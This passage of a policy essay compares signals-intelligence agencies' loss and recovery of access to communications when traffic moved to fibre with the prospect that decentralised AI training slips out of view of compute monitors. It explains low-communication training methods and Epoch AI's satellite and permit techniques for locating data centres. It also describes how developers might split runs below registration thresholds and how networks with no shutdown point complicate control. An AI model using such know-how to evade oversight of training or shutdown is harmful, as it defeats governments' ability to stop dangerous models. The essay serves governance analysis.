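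Section 702 also compels companies to help. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, quoted in Techdirt's *Privacy And Civil Liberties Board Mostly Unconcerned About PRISM Or Backbone Tapping*, distinguished collection from internet companies that provide services such as e-mail from "upstream" collection, which takes data from the companies that control the telecommunications backbone. The 2008 Act also gave legal immunity to companies that had cooperated before, The Washington Post reported, and a court later dismissed a lawsuit by AT&T customers on that ground. The suit relied on Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician who said the NSA had installed equipment in a secret room in San Francisco.

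In 2024, Congress widened the duty to help by expanding the definition of a service provider. The surveillance court had ruled that the existing definition left out some kinds of company that had become important in carrying traffic. Opponents feared that the government would use the new wording against small businesses. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, notes that the Justice Department has assured the oversight board that it applies the wording only to the services the court had excluded.

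Sweden faced the problem more directly because its signals intelligence agency, the FRA, had intercepted only traffic that travelled through the air. In June 2008, after large protests, parliament voted 143 to 138 to extend interception to cables. The law, which took effect in January 2009, obliges operators to deliver traffic that crosses the Swedish border to fixed handover points, where the FRA can collect what its permits cover. Parliament soon added a special court to grant those permits.

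A Dutch act of 2002 likewise let the intelligence services intercept communications in bulk only if they did not travel by cable. The Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 extended this power to cable traffic, subject to a minister's permission and approval by an independent board. Dutch voters rejected the act in an advisory referendum in March 2018, by 49 per cent to 47, with the rest casting blank votes. The government made some changes and brought it into force that May. The legal power did not by itself produce a working system, and the services made little use of bulk cable interception for several years. In 2024 a temporary act loosened some of the controls for investigations of states with offensive cyber programmes.

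Britain began Tempora under an existing law, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which allowed a minister to sign a broad warrant for communications with at least one end abroad, however they were carried. In December 2014 GCHQ held 18 such warrants, each covering a named communications company, and one more for interception it carried out itself. Parliament replaced the act in 2016 with one that described bulk interception openly. Courts later limited how several of these countries could use their powers.

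### Conditions on cable licences

A duty to help is hard to enforce if a cable's owner is abroad. However, companies need permission from the Federal Communications Commission to land a cable in the United States or take one over. When applicants had foreign owners, a group of lawyers from the FBI and the Departments of Defense, Justice and Homeland Security, known as Team Telecom, used this requirement to negotiate security terms with them.

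The model was an agreement with Global Crossing, one of the largest cable operators, made while an Asian company was buying it. Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Taps into Global Internet Cables Through Foreign Deals* (2013) dates the agreement to 2003. According to The Japan Times' *Strict rules help U.S. access data traffic on undersea cables* (2013), a *Washington Post* report, Global Crossing had to maintain a unit of American citizens with security clearances to ensure that surveillance requests were handled quickly and secretly. The Global Legal Post's *'Team Telecom' gets access to secret data in IT companies* adds that officials could demand physical entry within 30 minutes and that the company could not share some of the information with its own directors.

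These agreements ensured that a company could carry out a surveillance order when it received one, but they did not authorise any surveillance. The government's leverage was the licence, which the commission reportedly withheld until the operator accepted the terms, according to Engadget's *US reportedly uses security agreements to intercept data*.

An agency can start preparing to tap a cable while the cable is still being planned. In February 2007 Verizon asked for permission to build a new cable to East Asia. That month the NSA began work on a collection site at a landing station that ProPublica linked to the cable. The secure rooms were ready in September 2009, and the NSA planned to install its first equipment in the spring of 2010. This was the first collection site at a cable landing under Stormbrew, the NSA's partnership with Verizon.

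President Trump made Team Telecom a formal committee by executive order in 2020. It has since focused increasingly on keeping Chinese companies out of American cables. In August 2025 the commission adopted rules under which it presumes that applicants controlled by a foreign adversary should be denied a licence.

### How long the recovery took

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1985 | The NSA and AT&T begin Fairview |
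| 1988 | The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opens |
| Late 1990s | Most telephone companies begin to switch from satellites to fibre |
| October 2001 | The NSA starts collecting from American cables without court orders |
| 2003 | Global Crossing signs the model security agreement |
| 2007–2008 | Congress passes the two American laws |
| January 2009 | Sweden's law on cable interception takes effect |
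| 2011 | GCHQ launches Tempora |
| May 2018 | The Dutch law takes effect |

The NSA gained broad access to American cables 13 years after the first transatlantic fibre cable, and a lasting legal basis for that access after 20. Tempora came after 23 years and the Dutch law after 30. These intervals exaggerate how long the agencies lacked access, since satellites still carried much traffic in the early 1990s. Measured from the main switch to fibre in the late 1990s, the gap was perhaps five years for the United States and rather more than ten for Britain, although GCHQ had some access to cables before Tempora.

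Alarm about the agencies' loss of access peaked shortly before they regained it. Within months of the European Parliament's 2001 report, the NSA had access to four-fifths of America's international calls. The Parliament's committee could not have foreseen the September 11 attacks, which made governments and companies willing to do things they had previously refused or avoided. In 1999, for example, the Justice Department had blocked a narrower NSA proposal to analyse Americans' call records, and the NSA revived the idea after the attacks.

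The agencies had the technology to intercept fibre-optic traffic before they had permission to use it. In the United States, a crisis ended the wait, which might otherwise have lasted much longer. If monitors of AI compute adapt as the agencies did, they may face a similar delay, while training methods change from year to year.

### What the agencies did not get back

An agency with a satellite dish could decide by itself what to collect, but cable access depends on companies that can refuse, ask questions or tell others. One American company held discussions from early 2002 into 2003 about supplying call records, then decided against it. Another declined to hand over e-mail because it worried about legal liability. A third, which was already cooperating, asked in 2003 for a written legal opinion and an order to comply, and the Attorney General sent it a letter. Keith Alexander, Hayden's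 successor, said that losing the two most productive partnerships would leave American signals intelligence "irrevocably damaged".

British companies complied with GCHQ's warrants, but the Intelligence and Security Committee found that foreign companies generally did not. Britain claimed authority over them in a 2014 law, but the government had not tried to enforce it. The committee thought companies were competing for customers by promising privacy, which gave them a commercial reason to refuse.

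The agencies also came to depend on legislators. Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it, whereas the satellite station at Yakima needed no vote every few years to keep operating. The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board prepared a report on the Section 702 programme ahead of the April 2026 deadline.

Encryption then reduced what agencies could learn from the cables. Before 2013, much e-mail and web traffic crossed the internet unencrypted, so anyone who copied the signal could read it. After Snowden's disclosures, internet companies encrypted the connections between users and their servers, and between their own data centres. A cable tap now shows that somebody contacted a particular service and roughly how much data passed, but usually not what they wrote.

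This kind of encryption leaves the company with a readable copy, which it can give to a government that has legal power over the company. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company has no readable copy. WhatsApp extended end-to-end encryption to all of its roughly one billion users in April 2016. To read such messages, an agency has to get into one of the devices or find a copy stored without the same protection. That means working on individual targets, which is slower and more expensive than filtering a cable.

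### "Going dark" or a "golden age"

American police and intelligence officials had complained about encryption since the 1990s. By 2011 the FBI was using the phrase "going dark" for the growing gap between the communications it had a legal right to intercept and those it could read. That year Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, and Kenesa Ahmad responded with *"Going Dark" Versus a "Golden Age for Surveillance"*. The essay accepted that agencies had lost some access but argued that they had gained much more. Mobile phones recorded where people went, metadata revealed whom they knew, and companies held databases on almost everything else they did.

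Swire and Ahmad asked whether an agency would prefer the powers and techniques of 1990, with little encryption in its way, or those of 2011, with encryption but also with location records, contact records and large databases. They thought any agency would choose those of 2011. This is a good test because it compares everything an agency can learn, and a loss in one channel is easy to mistake for a loss overall.

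Evidence from GCHQ largely supports them. The Intelligence and Security Committee was surprised to learn that bulk interception was valuable mainly for information about the messages rather than for their content. Encryption hides much less of that information. *Scale of use*, part of David Anderson's official review of Britain's bulk powers, reports that in 2016, three years after Snowden's disclosures, just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reporting still drew on data from bulk interception warrants. The warrants also covered links other than cables, so this figure is an upper limit for cables alone.

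However, Anderson also found that content could be crucial to working out what individuals were planning. A list of contacts can identify a group of suspects without revealing whether they intend to do anything. The FBI's complaint was always strongest on access to content, because police usually know whom they are investigating and need evidence of what that person said. Agencies that search for unknown people in large amounts of data have therefore probably gained since 1990, while investigators who need the words of a known suspect have lost some of the access they had.

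Governments have not settled how far encryption should be allowed to limit their access to data. In December 2024, US security officials advised people to use encrypted messaging after Chinese hackers entered the networks of several American telephone companies. The hackers had reportedly reached the systems that the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for stored data from British customers after the British government secretly ordered it to provide access. In April 2025, the European Commission announced a roadmap for giving police lawful access to data. It presented the roadmap that June and left a separate technology roadmap on encryption for 2026.

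## The case that dispersed training will slip out of view

The interception agencies lost much of their satellite traffic because telephone companies moved it to fibre-optic cable. People who expect AI monitors to suffer a similar loss point to training methods that require chips to exchange much less data. Since 2023, researchers have reduced the volume of these exchanges enough for chips on different continents to train a model together over ordinary internet connections.

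Kryś and colleagues think this makes compute structuring, or splitting one run between several cloud companies, much more feasible. It would be hard to detect unless the companies shared information. Rahman found in a simulation that developers could, at extra cost, spread runs above the legal thresholds over sites that were each below proposed registration limits.

Kryś and colleagues also worry about "shutdownability", a government's ability to stop a model that turns out to be dangerous. Publishing a model's weights (the parameters set by training) already makes this harder. But anyone running a published model for large numbers of users still needs a cluster of specialised chips, and a government can go to the cluster's owner. A fully decentralised network would have no such owner. Alexander Long of Pluralis Research, a start-up that builds these networks, wrote about this "no-off problem"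 in 2024, and Kryś and colleagues knew of no clear solution a year later.

They leave open how far decentralised training will grow and whether that would be good or bad. They think it deserves attention now because so many people are trying to make it work. By their estimate, start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million by 2025. One, Prime Intellect, hoped to match o3, then among OpenAI's best models, by the end of that year.

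Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology argues, more radically, that AI was never a separate thing that governments could watch. The abstract of *It's Just Distributed Computing*, republished by The Living Library, calls AI "a general functionality of distributed computing". By this he means networked computing in general, not the training of one model at several sites. He divides this computing into data, computing power, networks and software, and finds that governing AI would require control of all four. *Rethinking AI Governance*, a related conference paper by Mueller (2024), adds that AI applications are so numerous and so hard to tell from other computing that "AI governance" is a meaningless concept. He would regulate particular uses of machine learning instead.

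Mueller's description fits the largest training runs poorly. Companies run them on specialised chips in a few enormous buildings, which are easy to distinguish from general computing. His argument would be much stronger if training moved to hardware that people also use for other things, such as the graphics cards in gaming computers. Whether training can move depends first on how much data the machines have to exchange.

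### Training over slow connections

When every site holds a full copy of the model, the sites usually exchange results after each training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long these exchanges would take for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over a typical home connection with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. At each step, a site would have to send one number per parameter and receive one back. At 32 bits per number, that is about 43 trillion bits, which would take about eight days to transfer. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models process) at 63 million per step, or about 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years.

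DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, makes the exchanges rarer. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023, and Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, give the procedure. All the sites start from the same weights, θ. Each then trains its own copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps without contacting the others. At the end, the first site has weights θ₁, the second has θ₂, and so on for all M sites. The method measures how far each copy has moved and takes the average:

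Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / M

It then uses Δ to update the shared weights, and every site starts the next round from the new weights. The update also includes part of the updates from earlier rounds, which produces a much better model than simply averaging the copies.

With 500 steps between exchanges, the model in Epoch AI's example would need about 470 exchanges instead of 235,000, and the total exchange time would fall from 5,000 years to a little over ten. Sending each number in 4 bits rather than 32 would reduce that to about 16 months. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the weights in pieces while training continues, so that much of the remaining exchange time no longer delays the run.

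Dispersed training produces a somewhat worse model for the same amount of computation, because the copies of the model at different sites drift apart between exchanges. The DiLoCo paper found only a small loss of quality with 500 steps between exchanges, but the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI calculates from tests by Charles and colleagues that moving from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run across 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of an ordinary one, though this estimate extrapolates a long way from the tests.

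Kryś and colleagues cite the same tests in the method's favour, because DiLoCo worked better as models grew and in certain settings outperformed ordinary training. Both readings can be correct, since one concerns the number of sites and the other the size of the model. The tests suggest that a few large sites would lose little by training together, while thousands of small ones would lose much more.

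Developers can also send only the most important changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so 896 bits replaced 131,072, about a 146-fold reduction. Participants kept a running record of what they had left out and added it to later rounds, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent.

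All of this still requires each participant to hold the whole model, which rules out home computers once models become large. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divide the model instead. Their system, built at Pluralis Research, splits an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages, and each participant's computer holds one stage. Text passes through the stages in order, and corrections pass back in reverse. Each handover would normally transfer 671 megabits, which takes several seconds on a good home connection. The system cuts this roughly a hundredfold by restricting the signal to a small number of dimensions.

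This design should work better as models grow. Doubling a model's width doubles the data that passes between stages but quadruples the computation inside each stage, so a slow connection delays training less. Adding more stages reduces this gain, because each one adds another handover.

Toth and Oprisa go further in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), letting each computer train one part of a model without waiting for signals from the other parts. In small tests on text, their model's error was within about 3 per cent of a conventionally trained model's. In simulations of unreliable networks, quality dropped sharply when fewer than about 60 per cent of the updates arrived in time. They have not yet tried the method on a large model.

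### The runs so far

Several groups have used these methods to train models from scratch. The compute figures in the table use the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, so random guessing scores 25 per cent.

| Run | Date | Parameters and training text | Compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
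| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | Late 2024 | 10 billion; 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 32.7% on MMLU |
| Consilience 40B (Nous Research) | 2025 | 40 billion; 1.2 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 24.2% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | March 2026 | 72 billion; 1.1 trillion tokens | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 67.1% on MMLU |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (Google) | April 2026 | 12 billion; amount of text not stated | Not stated | Over 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation |
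| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | July 2026 | 8.6 billion; 500 billion tokens | 3 × 10²² FLOP | Error close to that of a conventional run |

The first two runs showed that models could be trained over the internet, but the resulting models were weak. Llama 2 7B, a smaller model that Meta released in 2023, scored 41.7 per cent on the same test, well above INTELLECT-1. Consilience did no better than guessing. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presented the Consilience run as proof that the method worked at this size and announced a move "from provability to performance".

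Covenant-72B was the first of these models to do well against a conventional model of its size. Its MMLU score was slightly above the 65.6 per cent of Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests, including one of common-sense reasoning. Lidin and colleagues admit that the comparison is imperfect because the two models had different training data. The comparison also shows how far behind the run was, since Llama 2 was almost three years old.

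The methods improved considerably between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. INTELLECT-1's machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then took about eight minutes to exchange results, so they were training 82 per cent of the time. Covenant-72B was seven times as large, but its machines trained for 20 minutes at a time and took only 70 seconds to exchange results, which raised that share to 94.5 per cent.

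Covenant AI let anybody join its training run without approval. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, with an average of about 17 in each round. But each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* prices at about $50 an hour. Macrocosmos, which builds a competing system, concludes that almost nobody could afford to join.

Pluralis-8B comes much closer to training on home computers. The run lasted 40 days and used 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards, which joined 669 times and left 607 times in total. It processed 63 per cent as much text per unit of computing power as a conventional run on H100 chips. This is the best evidence for Mueller's view that AI training could become hard to separate from other computing. But the model was small, and the run used about a twentieth of Covenant-72B's compute.

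*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centres can provide. Google owns all the sites, so the training is distributed rather than decentralised. In a simulation with eight data centres, Google's method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, against 198 for conventional training. In tests on real models, average accuracy was 64.1 per cent with Google's method and 64.4 per cent with conventional training.

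In the original DiLoCo, every site had to finish its steps before any could go on. In Google's new method, each site sends its changes to a central program when it is ready, without waiting for the others. The program combines whatever has arrived, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text. Douillard and colleagues simulated a run on 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. Their method kept 88 per cent of the capacity doing useful work, compared with 58 per cent for conventional training that could shrink and grow around failures.

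Google designed this to cope with broken hardware and to use spare chips wherever they are. But a run that can continue after a power cut at one site can also continue after a government closes that site. A regulator could still order the company to stop the run, though that becomes harder if the sites are in several countries.

None of these runs was secret. Pluralis showed its run's progress and its participants' locations on a public website, and Covenant AI recorded participation on a blockchain. The runs show that training can happen outside large data centres, but a developer would need more than that to hide it.

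The decentralised runs also still had central points. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through the storage service of one American company, Cloudflare, and a validator program selected which participants' updates to include. A single service at Pluralis controlled who could join Pluralis-8B and which part of the model they would train. Avraham and colleagues say that no participant holds the complete model, but Pluralis hosted the services that saved the run's progress. So none of the leading projects is yet the network without an off-switch that Kryś and colleagues fear, although developers have removed several of the obstacles to building one.

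### The gap to the frontier

Epoch AI considers training over the internet technically feasible even at the scale of the largest current models, but doubts that anyone will gather enough chips to do it. In December 2025 it found that the largest internet-based runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than models such as xAI's Grok 4. These runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the largest conventional runs had recently grown fivefold a year. If both rates continued, internet-based runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

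To judge whether 20-fold growth could last, Epoch AI looked at other projects that pool hardware. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, a network could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4. The equipment behind Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, enough to build a data centre for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these cases, Epoch AI concluded that the networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger and that growth might continue for three to six years.

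These comparisons are generous. Kryś and colleagues point out that protein simulation and AI training are very different, so a network's speed at one is a poor guide to its speed at the other. Bitcoin attracted its hardware by paying the owners in a currency they could sell. Covenant-72B ran on a blockchain that also rewards contributors, but it has not yet attracted nearly as much investment.

The figures from 2026 point to slower growth in dispersed training. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which came about 15 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, the same rate as the frontier, so dispersed training would not be closing the gap. If the largest conventional runs have kept growing at their earlier pace since December 2025, they now use about 5,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B did. Epoch AI put the largest data centre at about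 300,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Colossus 2 has since reached about 1.1 million.

Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and larger runs may change it. Macrocosmos has announced distributed training of models with about a hundred billion parameters. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a trillion-parameter model on the blockchain that hosted Covenant-72B. Compute also depends on how much text a model learns from, so the number of parameters alone is a poor measure of it, as Consilience showed. Projects in this field have also fallen short of earlier ambitions. Prime Intellect trained its next and more capable model, INTELLECT-3, on a conventional cluster.

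Epoch AI expects the leading companies to avoid internet-based training because they can afford more efficient data centres. These companies link their own sites together, but the sites are large enough to be seen from above. By 2001, more than nine-tenths of international traffic in Central Europe had moved from satellites to cables, whereas a far smaller share of AI training has left the big data centres.

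The legal thresholds, however, lie far below the frontier:

| Threshold | Position of the decentralised runs |
|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (approval and monitoring under the treaty draft) | All four in the table above have passed it |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (prohibition under the treaty draft) | Covenant-72B reached about half of it |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU AI Act) | About 21 times Covenant-72B |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California) | About 210 times Covenant-72B |

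If decentralised runs grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, one would cross the European threshold in spring 2027, or in early 2028 at fivefold growth. Epoch AI draws a similar conclusion from its own figures. If enforcement relies on training happening in large data centres, decentralised projects limit how small a model the rules can reach. The prediction that monitors will lose sight of training is therefore much better supported for moderate-sized models than for the largest ones.

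### Falling compute needs and the shift to inference

This matters more over time because models of moderate size keep getting more capable. Developers find better training methods and data, so each year a given level of ability takes less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists both these efficiency gains and distributed training among the main threats to compute governance. The two reinforce each other, since a smaller run needs fewer chips, which are easier to spread out.

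As a modest example, Covenant-72B matched Llama 2 70B on MMLU with a little over half the compute, even though its participants trained it over the internet. Lidin and colleagues think the differences between the two models came mostly from data and training recipes. If such gains cut the compute needed for some dangerous ability to a third each year (a rate chosen only for illustration), an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 10²⁵ in two years and 10²⁴ in four. A decentralised network could then reach that ability while still a few years behind the frontier.

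Regulators therefore face pressure both to raise a fixed threshold and to lower it. Ansari notes that some people want a higher European threshold, including researchers who would raise it tenfold. But as training becomes more efficient, smaller runs can produce models that once required a run above the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. Efficiency also helps the companies with the most chips. Kryś and colleagues expect these companies to adopt any useful innovation from decentralised training and stay ahead, but their lead would not make models at an earlier level of ability any less dangerous.

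Developers also do a growing share of training by reinforcement learning, which suits dispersed hardware better than the earlier stages do. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. According to Kryś and colleagues, a model may process text a thousand times for every time its weights change, whereas ordinary training changes them after each batch. The computers that generate the attempts can work separately and return only text and scores. They need new weights periodically, but Epoch AI says they can keep working with a copy two to five updates old instead of stopping to wait.

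These computers don't need to be as powerful as those that adjust the weights. Kryś and colleagues cite a high-end Apple desktop computer with enough memory to run DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Generating text is slow and depends on memory speed, so it can occupy chips for longer than adjusting the weights does, even where it takes fewer operations. A FLOP threshold may therefore understate how much of the hardware in such a run could be elsewhere.

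Prime Intellect tried this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, the largest decentralised run of its kind that Epoch AI had found by the end of that year. More than 800 machines generated attempts for an existing model of 32 billion parameters, using four times as much compute as the machines that adjusted its weights. Prime Intellect managed to coordinate the work, but an independent evaluation suggested that INTELLECT-2 was worse than the model it started from. Kryś and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was decentralisation or a flaw that also affects conventional reinforcement learning.

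*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the European threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary approach, and finds that none of them covers inference, the work of running a finished model. That made sense when a model's abilities were more or less fixed at the end of training. Developers now get better answers from the same model by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts, and they give it tools and memory so that it can carry out long tasks. Ansari suggests, though not from measurement, that extra inference might in some cases make up for a hundredfold reduction in training compute. Even a much smaller effect would weaken the link between a model's training compute and its abilities.

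Inference is also easier to disperse than training. Many copies of a model can answer separate questions without exchanging data, so a slow connection between them does not slow them down. A government that had missed the training of a dangerous model might still find the large clusters that serve it to the public, but it would be less likely to find a group running a few hundred copies for its own purposes.

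Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that companies already have the basic technology for fifteen of them. Most of the evidence comes from large commercial providers, which can check their customers' identities and record their requests. None of the methods was adequate against a capable state that ran the models itself. Developers can also compress models until they fit on consumer hardware, and a person who runs one at home sends no requests that a provider could record.

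## The case that the largest training stays visible

Covenant-72B and its rivals are far smaller than the leading companies' models. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research compute governance, think that difference matters more than the new training methods. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they say that fears about dispersed training are overstated because very few organisations can assemble enough chips for a frontier model, however they arrange them.

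The argument starts with ownership. Only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train the largest models, even across several locations. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips ended up. Other developers have to rent hardware, and the companies they rent from already record how much hardware and network traffic each customer uses. If these companies shared their records with the government, a developer would find it hard to hide a training run by splitting it between several of them.

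Heim and Pilz also doubt that anybody could build the hardware in secret. Money, chips and suitable land are all scarce, and even a dispersed frontier run needs sites too big to hide. A developer who made each site small enough to hide would have to connect the sites with huge amounts of fibre-optic cable, and laying it would be conspicuous.

There is good evidence that ownership of AI chips is concentrated. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for its estimates of who owns AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, cites Epoch AI figures that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a particular company. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in a general category for China, and the rest belong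 to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is a small share of the total, but a million H100s would have nearly the capacity of Colossus 2.

Transformer adds the caveat that a developer who relied heavily on reinforcement learning might need neither very large sites nor new fibre. Ege Erdil, an Epoch AI researcher, told the publication that nobody yet understood this kind of training well enough to be sure.

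### How analysts find a site

Epoch AI maintains the most detailed public database of large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, the search for a data centre usually begins with a written source, such as a company announcement, a news report or a rumour on social media. Satellite images then help to narrow down the location.

Epoch AI's analysts learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, and further reading told them that some were in Madison County. They looked through images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land with long buildings on it. The buildings matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. Sometimes the analysts find sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in an Ohio business park, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres.

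From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse. Three kinds of equipment distinguish it:

- **Cooling units** stand around the building or on its roof, because the chips produce too much heat for indoor equipment alone. They are rectangular boxes with fans on top.
- **Backup generators**, usually diesel, stand in a row beside the building and may have visible exhaust stacks.
- **A substation** connects the site to the electricity grid. In the United States it is usually a grey slab covered with electrical equipment, while in China a building often encloses it.

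Local permits provide much of the information missing from the images. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American developer normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number and power of the generators. It may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Generators are often sized to run the whole site, so their total capacity gives a rough measure of the site's power, but the largest AI data centres increasingly install less backup. Many countries and some American localities don't publish permits.

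### From cooling towers to chips

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much power the chips can draw. In an image of one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates a unit's capacity from features such as the number and size of its fans. For these seven towers, it gives a total of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 each.

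A permit document provided a check. It puts the towers' capacity at 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute make one "cooling tower ton", which removes 4,396 watts of heat:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The count from space was therefore within 1 per cent of the permit. Epoch AI then has two formulas for getting from cooling to electricity:

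IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. The cooling overhead is between 1 and the PUE because the cooling also removes heat from power supplies and lighting.

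With a PUE of 1.2, 210.5 megawatts of cooling could serve between 175 and 210 megawatts of computing equipment. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that each building has only 79 megawatts of IT power. It does not explain the difference, though Google may have installed spare cooling towers. In this case, the cooling capacity is better treated as an upper limit on the building's IT power than as an estimate of it.

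The next step is to estimate the number of chips from the building's power. The AI chips use only part of it, because the servers' processors, memory and networking also need electricity, as does other equipment in the building. For non-Nvidia chips, Epoch AI assumes the building uses 1.74 times as much power as its AI chips, so about 45 of the 79 megawatts go to the chips. Dividing those 45 megawatts by the rated power of one chip gives the number of chips. Multiplying that number by each chip's speed at 8-bit precision, then dividing by an H100's 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, gives the building's capacity in H100-equivalents.

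No satellite image shows which chips are inside. Unless the company has said, Epoch AI infers the type from its estimates of what the company owned three months before the building opened. The answer makes an enormous difference at Omaha:

| Building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
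| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

If the projections are right, the fifth building will have the same power supply as the first but ten times the compute. An analyst who knew only the size and cooling of these buildings could not tell them apart.

Heim and Pilz made a similar point in late 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a site has, what type they are and how much electricity they use. This is consistent with their confidence about frontier training, which depends mainly on purchase records, cloud companies' data and the difficulty of building in secret.

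### How large the errors are

In theory, the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because the heat a given set of equipment removes depends on how its operator runs it. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it could compare the model with another estimate, such as one from a known number of chips, the model gave between 77 and 118 per cent of that value. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted it to fit the same reference data. Epoch AI more cautiously gives an estimate of IT power an 80 per cent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For one Omaha building, that means roughly 56 to 111 megawatts.

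Using several kinds of evidence helps analysts estimate a site's power. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources whose figures for total power ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much bigger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

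Some errors are discovered only when someone with inside knowledge shares it. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 an industry expert explained that several buildings at Meta's Prometheus were not for AI, and the estimate for the finished site fell from 1.2 million H100-equivalents to 1.0 million. The same month, a post by Oracle implied that less of Stargate Abilene was running than Epoch AI had thought.

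A factor of 1.4 matters little for judging whether a site could train a frontier model, but it matters much more for enforcing a precise limit on the site's compute, especially when combined with the uncertainty about the chips.

### How much of the world's compute Epoch AI has located

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows the world total, so Epoch AI estimates it from chip sales and compares it with the combined capacity of the sites it has found.

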